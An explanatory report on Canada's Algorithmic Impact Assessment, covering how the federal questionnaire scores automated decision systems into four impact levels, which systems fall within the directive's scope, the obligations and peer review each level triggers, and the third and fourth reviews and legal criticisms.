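# Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Automated Government Decisions

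## How the questionnaire was built and which systems it covers

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire that Canadian federal departments must complete and publish before they use an automated system to make or support official decisions about people or businesses. Such a system might sort permit applications by complexity, estimate the chance that a transaction is fraudulent, or select job applicants for interviews. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The requirement comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making ("the directive"), a government-wide rule that took effect on 1 April 2019 and sets obligations for each level.

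The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), which supports the Treasury Board in setting administrative policy for the federal government, maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. The version in TBS's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a web page dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about consultation and safeguards. The senior official whose program uses the system, normally an assistant deputy minister, is responsible for the answers. TBS advises departments to have a team fill in the form, including people who know the clients, the business process, the data and the software. The team completes it at the start of the design phase, when the result can still shape the project, and again before launch, to check that the answers match what the developers built. The department then publishes the final version in English and French on the Open Government Portal,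 a federal website.

Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting the department's lawyers and monitoring outcomes. Others increase with the level, including review by outside experts and required human involvement in the decision. Departments assess their own systems. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two of the TBS officials in charge of the tool. Kaye reports that departments need not work with TBS on their answers, though Deshaies thought the assessments were more robust when they did.

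### Administrative law and the status of a directive

The directive covers administrative decisions, whatever technology a department uses to make them. It defines these as decisions that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Canadian law already constrains officials who make such decisions, above all through procedural fairness, which requires the government to provide more process the more a decision matters to the person affected. The directive's four impact levels apply much the same sliding scale to software. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a TBS staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, describes the directive as an extension of established principles of human decision-making into automation.

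Several of its duties have recognisable precedents in that body of law. A department must give notice that a system will take part in the decision. Afterwards it must explain how and why the decision was made, which corresponds to an official's duty to give reasons. It must also provide recourse, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) requires only "any applicable recourse options" for challenging the decision, which means options that already exist. A white paper from the Government of Canada (2018), *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, had gone further and proposed that anyone who received a negative decision should be able to have an informed human case assessor look at it afresh.

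The Treasury Board issued this directive under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act. A directive is a formal instruction that requires departments to take or avoid certain actions, though it is not a statute. The consequences of ignoring it can range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. When Bitar and colleagues wrote for the 2022–23 review, the Treasury Board Secretariat had not yet disciplined anyone under the directive.

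It is less clear what the directive gives people outside government. Cofone (2026), in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, argues that a sister instrument, the Directive on Privacy Practices, creates no enforceable obligation or individual rights, and blames this for the uneven quality of privacy assessments. Cofone writes about privacy, not the AIA, but the point probably carries over because both rules are Treasury Board directives. A person who is refused a benefit by a department may challenge the refusal under ordinary administrative law. It is much less certain that they could do anything about a missing AIA alone.

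### From white paper to working tool

The idea of a scored test is older than the directive. TBS opened a draft of its white paper to public comment in October 2017. The November draft dropped an appendix containing a "risk test", on the ground that it belonged in a directive. According to the April 2018 version, more than 140 federal institutions ran programs, some critical to people's well-being and others not, and it made little sense to govern them all with equal rigour. TBS would therefore build a tool to help institutions judge how much automation suited a program, and governance could then be linked to the risk score.

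The white paper also warned that human review was not an easy solution, because officers would have to bring themselves to question a recommendation that looked authoritative, and would need both the original file and the machine's rationale to do so.

That same month the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a process for public agencies that included a period for public comment and another for due process challenges. The 2021 text of the directive includes neither step. Departments publish their answers, but they don't have to invite comment first, and there is no set procedure for disputing the assessment itself.

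The fullest account of the early design comes from Noel Corriveau, a Department of Justice lawyer on assignment to TBS as special advisor on AI. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Corriveau's 2018 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, begins with public distrust of government AI. In a May 2018 Ipsos poll, only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable for government to use AI in policies such as deciding who can immigrate, and only 30% accepted algorithms that decide who gets support such as employment insurance. Corriveau argued that an impact assessment would inform decisions, help departments comply with the law, and serve as evidence of due diligence, which could limit the government's liability.

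Corriveau argued for a questionnaire because earlier impact assessments had been text-heavy. An electronic survey with exportable results would give researchers and civil society a standard way to compare the decisions the government was automating. It would also show officials which answers added risk and where they could reduce it. The questions covered what the system did, what kind of decision resulted, whether the department kept an audit trail, and whether the criteria were objective or left room for discretion. Corriveau wrote that the team cared "a lot" about this last point.

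Every answer could add or remove points in five categories:

- the effect on individuals, businesses and communities
- the effect on government operations
- the complexity of the system
- data management
- procedural fairness

In the paper, the team described scoring as its "greatest challenge". It had developed two methods and considered neither optimal. Corriveau asked workshop participants for alternatives and for real cases to test whether the tool assigned the right levels.

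The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* is an early public version of the questionnaire. It had around 57 questions, took 35 minutes, and referred to the directive as still "proposed". Its scoresheet used the five categories, which TBS later replaced with separate scores for risk and mitigation. TBS developed the tool in the open. It released a later version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (version 0.10.0), under the permissive open-source MIT licence and invites reuse outside the federal government. Answers stay on the user's own computer, and TBS encourages departments to run the tool as often as they need. This helps teams that are still designing their systems, but it also lets officials try different answers and see how the level changes before anyone outside sees a result.

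The directive came into force on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply. In *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, Karanicolas (2019) called the transparency provisions a game-changer for public debate but wanted a wider scope and a proper channel for complaints about biased results. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a 2021 paper, classed the Canadian tool as a checklist-style assessment. Hall defended the scoring in the interview with Kaye, saying that it ties the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk.

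### The five tests of scope

A system needs an AIA only if it passes five tests, which TBS explains in the 24 June 2025 version of the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

The directive applies only to systems used by departments as defined in the Financial Administration Act, a category of about 97 institutions. The department must also have developed or procured the system after 1 April 2020, or have significantly modified an older one since then. Significant modifications include better analytical capabilities, a new population of clients or a transfer to another department's service. Security patches, a move to cloud hosting and minor retraining do not count. A system from 2019 can therefore stay outside the directive indefinitely if it is never significantly modified.

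The system must also play a part in an administrative decision, though the part can be small. The directive applies even if the software only produces a score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees before making the final decision. The clients may be businesses, federal employees, or non-Canadians abroad.

The system must also assist or replace human judgment, which makes it an "automated decision system" in the directive's vocabulary. This test does most of the sorting, and technical sophistication has little to do with it. Software that summarises a client's file for the officer who decides on eligibility is covered, because choosing what matters in a file is part of the officer's thinking. Software that restricts a program to people aged 18 or over, where the regulation plainly sets that limit, is not covered, because nobody had any judgment to exercise. Other pairs in the TBS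 guide follow the same line:

| Task | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applications | By complexity, on criteria that the machine defined | By age or province of residence, under rules in legislation |
| Chatbot | Recommends a course of action to an officer | Points a client to government websites |
| Checking | Estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Confirms that the mandatory fields of a form are filled in |

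Residence is a less clear example than age because officials sometimes have to weigh evidence about where a person lives. The department makes the initial judgment in cases like this and can get advice from its lawyers and from TBS.

Finally, the system must be in production or being prepared for it. Production means use that affects real clients, which includes a small pilot if its outputs feed into decisions about some of them, but not a laboratory trial on sample data.

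### What falls outside, and why

The largest institutional gap in the coverage of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is the Canada Revenue Agency, which deals with almost every adult in the country. TBS attributes this solely to the agency's founding statute, which exempts it from the directive. Another statute exempts Invest in Canada, which promotes foreign investment. The Canadian Armed Forces fall outside the statutory definition of a department, although National Defence falls within it. Under the directive's 2023 text, agencies could voluntarily adopt its requirements by signing an agreement with TBS.

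National security systems are exempt under the Policy on Service and Digital, the directive's parent policy. Still, TBS describes its approach as evolving and asks departments to meet every requirement that would not injure national security. It adds that departments can sometimes publish an AIA even for these systems, because the form avoids sensitive information. Following this guidance is voluntary, and outsiders cannot readily tell how often departments do so.

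TBS excludes research on the grounds that the requirements would burden researchers and discourage departments from exploring what the technology can do. This seems defensible as long as pilots on real clients remain covered. TBS also excludes AI that plays no part in administrative decisions, such as spam filters and drafting aids, because it does not directly affect anyone's rights, though privacy and security rules still apply to it. The exclusion is harder to justify for models that inform policy, since they may affect how thousands of people are treated without deciding any individual case. TBS only suggests voluntary compliance for these models.

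The government has widened the directive's scope at least once in response to objections. The 2021 text covered only services to clients outside government, which left out federal employees and their managers' use of hiring software. The 2023 text removed that restriction. Bitar and colleagues report that ministers' offices, academics and journalists had complained about the scope, and that revelations about AI in federal hiring strengthened the calls for change.

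A second change is that the directive most likely now covers the Agents of Parliament, the independent watchdogs that include the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. Section 9.1.1 of the 2021 and 2023 texts excluded seven of their offices by name. In autumn 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed deleting the section to extend protection to more clients. The scope guide from the Government of Canada (2024) still listed the agents as excluded, but the June 2025 version no longer mentions them. If the exclusion has ended, the Privacy Commissioner's office would now have to publish an AIA for any system of its own that passes the five tests.

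## How answers become an impact level

A department's answers to the questionnaire produce two scores. Answers about risk add up to the raw impact score, and answers about consultation and safeguards add up to the mitigation score. If the mitigation score is high enough, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

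### The questions and their points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides the risk questions into six areas and the mitigation questions into two. A 2025 revision changed most of the figures, so the table shows the October 2025 and 2024 versions side by side.

| Area | Questions, 2024 | Maximum points, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Maximum points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 16 | 27 | 10 | 22 |
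| System | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 10 | 44 | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **51** | **126** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 32 | 44 | 37 | 65 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **34** | **46** | **41** | **75** |

The data and impact areas account for 107 of the 169 risk points in the 2025 version. The question wording used here comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (spring 2025). In the data area, departments state whether the system uses personal information, how highly classified its input is, who collected the training data and whether that data represents the clients. In the impact area, they separately rate the decision's effects on rights and freedoms, on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy,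 on health, on economic interests and on the environment. Each rating uses a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Departments also answer questions such as "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?", which has four options from "Reversible" to "Irreversible".

The other four areas are worth 62 points in total. Under "project", a department states whether the work attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, and whether fraudsters might target the system. The system questions cover who built and configured the software and whether a non-automated alternative exists for a long outage. Under "algorithm", the department states whether the method is a trade secret, whether it will be "difficult to interpret or to explain", and whether it will keep learning in use. For the decision, officials tick every category that applies, such as social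 assistance, employment or border management. The eight boxes are worth eight points in total, so each is probably worth one.

The spring 2025 text gives no point values. Those are in the tool's source code, where the number at the end of each answer's label is its weight. In the Government of Canada's notes to the code, the example is a "Yes" labelled "item1-3", which adds three points, and a "No" labelled "item2-0", which adds none. Published assessments can also show the points beside each answer, so readers can check the sum. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which covers a prototype AI assistant meant to reduce a backlog of pay cases, shows that the department's answer of "Design" to the question about the project's phase added no points.

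TBS has described only in general terms how it chooses the weights, saying that each question's value reflects the level of risk the question introduces or mitigates. Kaye reports from interviews with TBS officials that a question's points depend on its significance relative to the others, and that using personal data adds points. Neither account would let an outsider work out why the impact area is worth 52 points.

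A system that received every available point for impact and none anywhere else would have a raw impact score of 52, or 31% of the maximum, which is Level II. Full marks for both impact and data would take it to 63%, which is Level III. Even a decision with the most severe effects cannot put a system at Level IV unless the system also collects points for its data, its software or the circumstances of the project.

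### From points to a level

The rule for combining the scores was the same in 2024 as it is now. With the October 2025 maximum of 75 mitigation points, it works as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 60 (80% of 75), the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 60 or more, the current score is 85% of the raw impact score.

The current score as a percentage of 169 then determines the level. For example, a hypothetical system with a raw impact score of 90 would start at Level III, because 90 is 53.3% of 169. If the department earns 60 mitigation points, the current score falls to 76.5, or 45.3%, and the system moves down to Level II. With 59 points, the department gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III.

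The deduction is all or nothing. A department with 20 mitigation points and one with 59 get the same result, as do departments with 60 and 75. Even a department that qualifies will often see no change in its level, because the deduction only matters for raw scores a little above a boundary. The bands convert into whole points like this:

| Level | Percentage | Raw score, no deduction | Raw score, with deduction |
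|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | 0–42 | 0–49 |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | 44–84 | 52–99 |
| III (high) | 51–75% | 87–126 | 102–149 |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | 129–169 | 152–169 |

So a system with good safeguards needs about 90% of all the risk points before it clearly reaches Level IV.

Some scores are missing from the table because TBS publishes the bands in whole percentages, which leaves gaps between them. For example, scores of 85 (50.3%) and 86 (50.9%) both fall between the top of Level II and the bottom of Level III. Rounding to the nearest whole number would put 85 in Level II and 86 in Level III, while rounding down would put both in Level II. The online form assigns a level automatically, so its code must handle these scores in some way, but neither TBS's explanation of the scoring nor the notes to the code give a rounding rule. Only a few scores are affected,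 but for a system with one of them, the rounding rule determines which obligations apply.

### Safeguards that count and safeguards that do not

TBS also states that carrying out the measures the directive requires for a level does not change that level. This rule applies once the form has produced a level, whereas the 15% deduction depends on the safeguards a department reports when it fills in the form. A department therefore cannot lower a project from Level III to Level II by meeting the Level III obligations. To change the level, it must complete a new AIA with updated information about the project, and any safeguards it has added by then can count towards the mitigation score.

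A team can get credit on the form for planned work as well as finished work. The questions begin "Will you" for a team in the design phase and "Have you" for a team close to launch. A project can therefore start at a lower level because of measures its team has only promised. If the team hasn't carried them out by the second assessment, before launch, the project should lose the deduction.

The questionnaire gives credit for some safeguards that the directive already requires of every department. These include letting clients challenge a decision, monitoring the system's performance, and carrying out Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus), the federal method for assessing how a measure affects people by gender, age, disability, race and other factors. A department can therefore earn part of its deduction just by following the directive. This makes a high mitigation score weaker evidence of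 unusual care, although 80% is a demanding threshold and baseline compliance alone may not reach it.

### When the answer is unknown

TBS tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions, not knowing the answer makes the system look safer.

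The two effects do not cancel out. Lost mitigation points matter only if they bring the department below the 80% threshold, while every lost risk point lowers the raw impact score. On average, each data question is worth up to 3.4 points. A team that could not answer three of them might leave out about ten points, or 6% of the maximum, which is enough to move many systems near a boundary down a level.

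The practical argument for the instruction is that much about a system is still undecided at the first assessment, so assuming the worst would put many projects in a higher level than they belong in. That argument is weaker at the second assessment, when the system exists and someone should know the answers. A more cautious rule would give unknown risks the highest score until the team found the answers.

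The 2025 revision partly addressed this problem by letting departments answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represents their clients and whether biases in that data could lead to discrimination. They must then explain why. The published text doesn't give the points for "Unsure", so it isn't clear whether that answer raises the score. But the doubt now appears in the public record, whereas under the general instruction it would look like a reassuring answer.

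### What the 2025 revision changed

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 version had one question about the system's capabilities, worth no points, and two about the algorithm, worth six. Technology accounted for less than 5% of the raw impact score. The system and algorithm areas now account for 32 of 169 points, or 19%. The new questions cover who is accountable for the system, whether it learns as it runs, and how it uses protected characteristics such as race or disability. Departments must also state whether they have checked for proxies, which are variables that could stand in for those characteristics.

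The project area shrank from 27 points to 22. The data and impact areas gained points, but their combined share of the total fell from 68% to 63%. Consultation grew fastest, from two points to ten. It now includes separate questions about whether the department consulted the clients the system will affect most and those it will harm.

TBS revised some of the questions. An autumn 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the AIA tool*, listed seven client groups, including Indigenous Peoples, racialized people and seniors, with a question on whether each would be subject to the system. It also had a question about uses that would pose "undue risks" to clients. By spring 2025, TBS had replaced the list with a single question about "equity denied groups" and a box for describing how the department would protect them, and had removed the question about undue risks.

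TBS also corrected its description of the levels. In 2024 it wrote that they differed in reversibility and duration, with Level I decisions being reversible and brief and Level IV decisions irreversible and perpetual. But the score had always depended on more than those two factors, because the form had 51 risk questions. The current description adds the context in which the system operates and the risk associated with its data.

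Raw scores from the two versions are not comparable because the maximum rose by a third. A raw score of 60 was 48% of the maximum in 2024 and is 36% now. Percentages are easier to compare, but they summarise answers to different questions. TBS kept the older form available alongside the new one until 31 December 2025, so anyone reading an assessment from late that year needs to check which form the department used.

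### Objections to the scoring

The most obvious objection is that departments score their own systems. The officials who want to launch a system also answer the questions about its risks, many of which call for judgment. TBS can ask for documentary evidence, and outside experts review projects at Level II and above. According to peer review guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), these reviewers assess the AIA and its supporting documents, including the integrity of the content. Peer review is a real check, but a team that understates its risks enough to score at Level I does not need one, so nobody outside the department has to look at its assessment.

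Another objection is that the scores are less exact than they look. Research Money's early article *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed criticisms from a commentator, McKelvey, that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation tool and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. The second criticism seems correct near the boundaries between levels. Without the deduction, a raw score of 87 is Level III and a score of 84 is Level II, and answering "Yes" instead of "No" in the example from the code makes a three-point difference. In the middle of a band, an error of that size does not change the level, so the result is less sensitive to small errors than a score out of 169 suggests.

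The total score also doesn't show which answers produced it. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The immigration department had rated the system's impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", yet the system came out at Level II, which the researchers regard as a mismatch. This can easily happen because the rights rating is one of dozens of answers, and the others can outweigh it. Someone who sees only "Level II" cannot tell whether the points came from the effect on applicants or from how the department handles data.

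Critics have also argued that closed questions reveal little about why a system might fail. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) discusses a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The paper objects to subjective yes/no questions with no room to elaborate, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", and notes that the assessment asked only about the general type of training data. It concludes that such assessments describe a system's effects but neglect the technical details that might cause them.

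The 2025 revision addresses much of this. The spring 2025 text drops the question about high stakes, and its risk sections now contain more than forty prompts for a written answer. For example, departments must describe the model and explain why they chose it. The question about whether the algorithm is hard to interpret is still yes or no. Das and colleagues counted only nine risk questions out of 65 that called for a long explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the new text. The department may have filled in the visa assessment on an older form, or the researchers may have left out follow-up prompts. Either way, written answers probably do not affect the level, because the code attaches weights to the options that a department selects. A careless explanation would then earn the same score as a thoughtful one.

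The form has had little testing with people who have to fill it in. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, ran a study with 38 students on a university AI ethics course. In an 80-minute online class in March 2023, teams of three or four played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team assessed one of two imagined products, a general-purpose video chatbot or a version that interviewed job candidates. Some teams used version 0.10.0 of the Canadian tool, and the others used forms from Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council.

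After filling in a form, half of the students named a different value as the most urgent for their product. Their average rating of how much responsibility machine learning experts bear for fixing problems also rose, by 0.26 points overall and by 0.42 among those who used the Canadian form, the largest increase for any of the three forms. Johnson and Heidari suggest that the Canadian form's detailed mitigation section may be the reason. They ran no significance tests, and the students were not assessing a real system for a real department, so these results are only suggestive.

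The students' complaints about the Canadian form are more useful, because they concern features that anyone can check. Several could not work out how their answers produced the scores, even though the form displayed running totals. One wanted to review a finished draft to see which choices would have lowered the score. That would help a team redesign its system, but a dishonest team could use it just as easily to pick lower-scoring answers. Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot struggled because the form assumes a known use. This should be less of a problem for federal departments, which assess a system for a particular decision.

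Another student noticed that many mitigation questions asked only whether a procedure existed, so a department could write its own, however minimal, and still answer "Yes". The spring 2025 text follows several of these questions with a request to summarise the process or link to it, but the form sets no minimum standard for what the process must contain.

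## What each impact level requires, and how reviews have changed it

The impact level determines how much checking a system gets before launch. Under the directive's April 2023 text, a department could launch a Level I system without outside review or formal approval, while a Level IV system needed review by two experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. TBS amended the directive in June 2025. According to later TBS guidance, peer review and human involvement still depend on the level, but the guidance does not restate every requirement, so some of the 2023 rules may have changed.

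### Duties at every level

A system at any impact level needs a published AIA before it goes into production. The department's privacy officials should review the AIA before it is published. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, legal consultation begins while the project is still a concept, before the department builds or buys anything. Among other things, the lawyers can confirm that the program has the authority to automate the decision and check for licence terms that would prevent the department from testing a supplier's software.

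The same guidance, dated May 2026, lists testing, outcome monitoring and recourse among the duties that are the same at every impact level. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives more detail. Before launch, a department had to set up processes to test its data and model for unintended bias. After launch, it had to check outcomes on a schedule to catch unintended results and confirm that the system complied with the law. It also had to make sure its data was relevant, accurate and up to date, assess security risks, and publish information on how well the system met the program's objectives.

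The 2023 rules also required departments using proprietary software to keep every released version and retain the government's right to test the software, and to let outsiders audit it, if an investigation or court case made that necessary. Without that right, a supplier could refuse to let anyone examine the system. The current guidance still refers departments to a clause on access to proprietary systems.

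Departments must also review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. TBS suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, for busy services and for fast-changing environments, but each department chooses its own interval.

A department that cannot meet a requirement may apply for an exception. The Government of Canada's June 2025 scope guide requires a written rationale and approval from both the assistant deputy minister in charge and the department's chief information officer. The request then goes to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, an internal federal body.

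### Duties that rise with the level

The April 2023 text set these requirements:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same, plus published documentation about the system | Same as III |
| Explanation | Published, for common results | Given to the client with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as II | Same as II |
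| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| GBA Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Training | None | Documentation for staff | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a way to verify completion |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

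Departments also needed recovery and continuity plans for Level III and IV systems, in case the software became unavailable.

At Level II, clients gained most from the duty to explain decisions. At Level I, a department only had to publish a general account of how the system reached common results. From Level II up, it had to explain to anyone refused a benefit or service the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision. It also had to tell them about any relevant recourse.

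The 2023 text allowed a Level II system to refuse an application with no human involved. At Level III, the process had to include specific points for human intervention, and a person had to make the final decision. Approval to launch the system also had to come from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, instead of the assistant deputy minister, whose own program stood to benefit.

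That boundary makes the 15% deduction for safeguards important. Under the 2023 rules, a department with good safeguards on paper could have its system lowered from Level III to Level II by the deduction. The department then no longer needed the deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision, which was one of the directive's strongest safeguards.

The requirement that a human make the decision did not specify how carefully, so an officer who accepted every recommendation would have complied. The 2018 white paper had raised this risk, but the 2023 text did little about it beyond requiring training.

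At Level IV, approval passed from civil servants to ministers, who answer to Parliament for what the government does.

### How a peer review works

The 2023 text listed who could review a system but included almost nothing on how to conduct the review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, first issued in January 2025, sets out a procedure.

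Reviewers may come from governments, universities, civil society organisations or private firms, or from an advisory board that TBS specifies. They should have at least five years of relevant work experience, though a department can accept a mix of education and experience instead. They also need the appropriate security clearance. One expert is enough at Levels II and III, but TBS strongly recommends several at every level, since reviews require both technical and ethical expertise.

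The department chooses the reviewers and vets them for conflicts of interest. TBS treats past involvement in the project, personal or professional ties, and payment for the review as possible conflicts. It recommends experts from outside the department and cautions against two departments reviewing each other's systems. But it does not ban payment, so a contractor hoping for more work can still review a department's system if the department decides it has dealt with the conflict.

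TBS suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers first check the AIA's answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, they should stop until the department has addressed them. This order is sensible because a review against the wrong level's requirements would be of little use.

The reviewers then look for gaps in compliance with the directive and examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model and its readiness for real use. They should have access to the model where possible but do not have to reproduce its results.

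Reviewers separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. At Levels II and III, they produce a single report, even if several experts took part. Level IV requires at least two independent reports. The project lead then prepares a response, and the assistant deputy minister considers the report and the response before launch. The department can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and the guide gives reviewers no power to block the system.

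The department must publish the report in English and French before the system goes into production. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, it can publish a plain-language summary instead, with a justification. The department writes the summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer. TBS encourages the department to publish its response to the review but does not require it. Someone who reads only the summary may not be able to tell how serious the reviewers' concerns were or whether the department acted on them.

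The 2023 text also let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting the experts. This was a poor substitute, because a journal's referees would have had no reason to check the AIA. TBS proposed removing the option in 2024, and its guide does not include it.

### The third review, 2022–2023

Many of the 2023 requirements came from the directive's third review. *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2023) summarised the changes in a message to departments from Catherine Luelo, the government's chief information officer. The changes took effect on 25 April 2023 and included extending the directive to internal services.

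The review also changed when the public sees the documents. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* recommended that departments release the AIA before production and publish at least a summary of the peer review, and the amendments adopted both recommendations. Earlier publication gives outsiders a chance to object before the system affects anyone.

Bias testing now had to cover the model as well as the data, because a model can treat groups differently even when its data looks balanced, for example if its developers chose a poor target for it to predict. The review also produced the criteria for explanations described above, so a department could no longer satisfy the directive by telling a refused applicant only that software had assessed the file.

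The amendments also lengthened the review cycle to two years and allowed the chief information officer to request an extra review at any time. The longer cycle gave departments more stable rules, and the extra reviews let TBS respond sooner if the technology changed quickly.

Departments had until 25 October 2023 to make new systems comply, and until 25 April 2024 to make existing systems meet the new requirements on explanation, bias testing, data governance, peer review and GBA Plus.

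### The fourth review, 2024–2025

The fourth review focused more on whether departments were following the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* lists "increase and verify departmental compliance" as one of the review's goals. The Secretariat set out the proposed wording in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and consultation closed on 8 January 2025.

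TBS issued the amended directive in June. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from a trade body for digital advertising, summarised it that week. Together with TBS's own later guidance, the note confirms some of the proposals but leaves others uncertain:

| Subject | Proposal, November 2024 | Outcome, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Test for infringements before launch, and monitor compliance with human rights obligations afterwards | Monitoring adopted, according to IAB Canada; testing before launch unconfirmed |
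| Complaints and overrides | Record client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use them to correct problems | Unconfirmed; IAB Canada mentions documentation requirements but does not describe them |
| Approval at Levels I and II | Assistant deputy minister approves the system | Departments must approve the AIA when they review it; approval of the system itself unconfirmed |
| Reporting to TBS | Send TBS a summary before launch showing that the system is fair, effective, transparent and compliant | A second reporting clause exists, with the same number as the proposed one, so TBS probably adopted it |

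The record of overrides may be the most useful of these ideas. If officers often reverse a system's recommendations, the system may be inaccurate. If they never do, the system may be very good, or the officers may be approving whatever it recommends. Without a record, a department might not realize that it needs to check individual files to find out which.

The summary would give TBS a short account of each system before launch, so it would not have to find out about the system from the portal. TBS also proposed to monitor how departments carried out the directive and to publish an annual summary of their reporting. Its current guidance describes it as responsible for overseeing compliance. But each department would write the pre-launch summary of its own system, so these summaries would count as verification only if TBS tested some of them against evidence.

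The draft also proposed changing the requirements for each level. It would extend notice and basic training to Level I, where the 2023 text required neither. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. This would address the problem of the officer who approves everything. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since confirmed only that the extent of human involvement increases with the level.

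The final text differs from the draft in at least some ways. The peer review requirement is clause 6.3.7 in current guidance but was 6.3.6 in the draft. The draft left out the separate requirement for continuity plans, but the final text probably kept it, because TBS still tells departments to show peer reviewers their contingency plans at Levels III and IV.

Another difference is that the draft had no transition period for existing systems. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a paper on Canadian AI compliance, reports that systems developed or procured before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended directive. TBS does not mention this deadline in its AIA guidance, published less than a month before it, but the date is plausible because existing systems also received a year in 2023. If it is right, the transition is over and older systems within the directive's scope must now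 meet the amended rules.

### Enforcement and legal criticisms

From a legal point of view, the directive's main weakness is that the government enforces it against itself. Peer review and TBS oversight provide some check on a department's self-assessment. The proposal to require approval at Levels I and II would make one person clearly accountable. It would add a much weaker check, though, because the approval would come from the assistant deputy minister who already answers for the AIA, rather than from someone independent.

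Sanctions are also internal. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure it considered appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allowed. A separate compliance framework describes the consequences for institutions and individuals. These provisions give the Treasury Board considerable power over departments but do not require it to act, and they offer no remedy to people harmed by a non-compliant system.

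The November 2024 draft removed the section on consequences. This might have made little practical difference, because the compliance framework is a separate document. But it would have made the sanctions harder for outsiders to find, an odd change for a review meant to improve compliance.

People affected by a decision have no direct right to enforce the directive either, because its recourse clause covers only the decision itself. The fourth review proposed that recourse be "timely, effective, and easy to access", which would improve existing routes without creating a new one.

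The directive can still help someone who challenges a decision by other means. A refused applicant who knows which factors the system used can better argue that the decision was unreasonable. A published AIA might also show that the department promised a safeguard it never provided. How much weight a court would give such evidence is uncertain, but without the directive the applicant might not have it.

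Vague standards make the directive harder to enforce, even internally. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a House of Commons committee that people had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" and that nobody had developed one. The 2023 clause on bias, for example, required departments to develop processes for testing but set no threshold for an unacceptable difference between groups. The peer review guide gives reviewers a checklist and a report template, which helps, but they still have to decide for themselves what counts as good enough.

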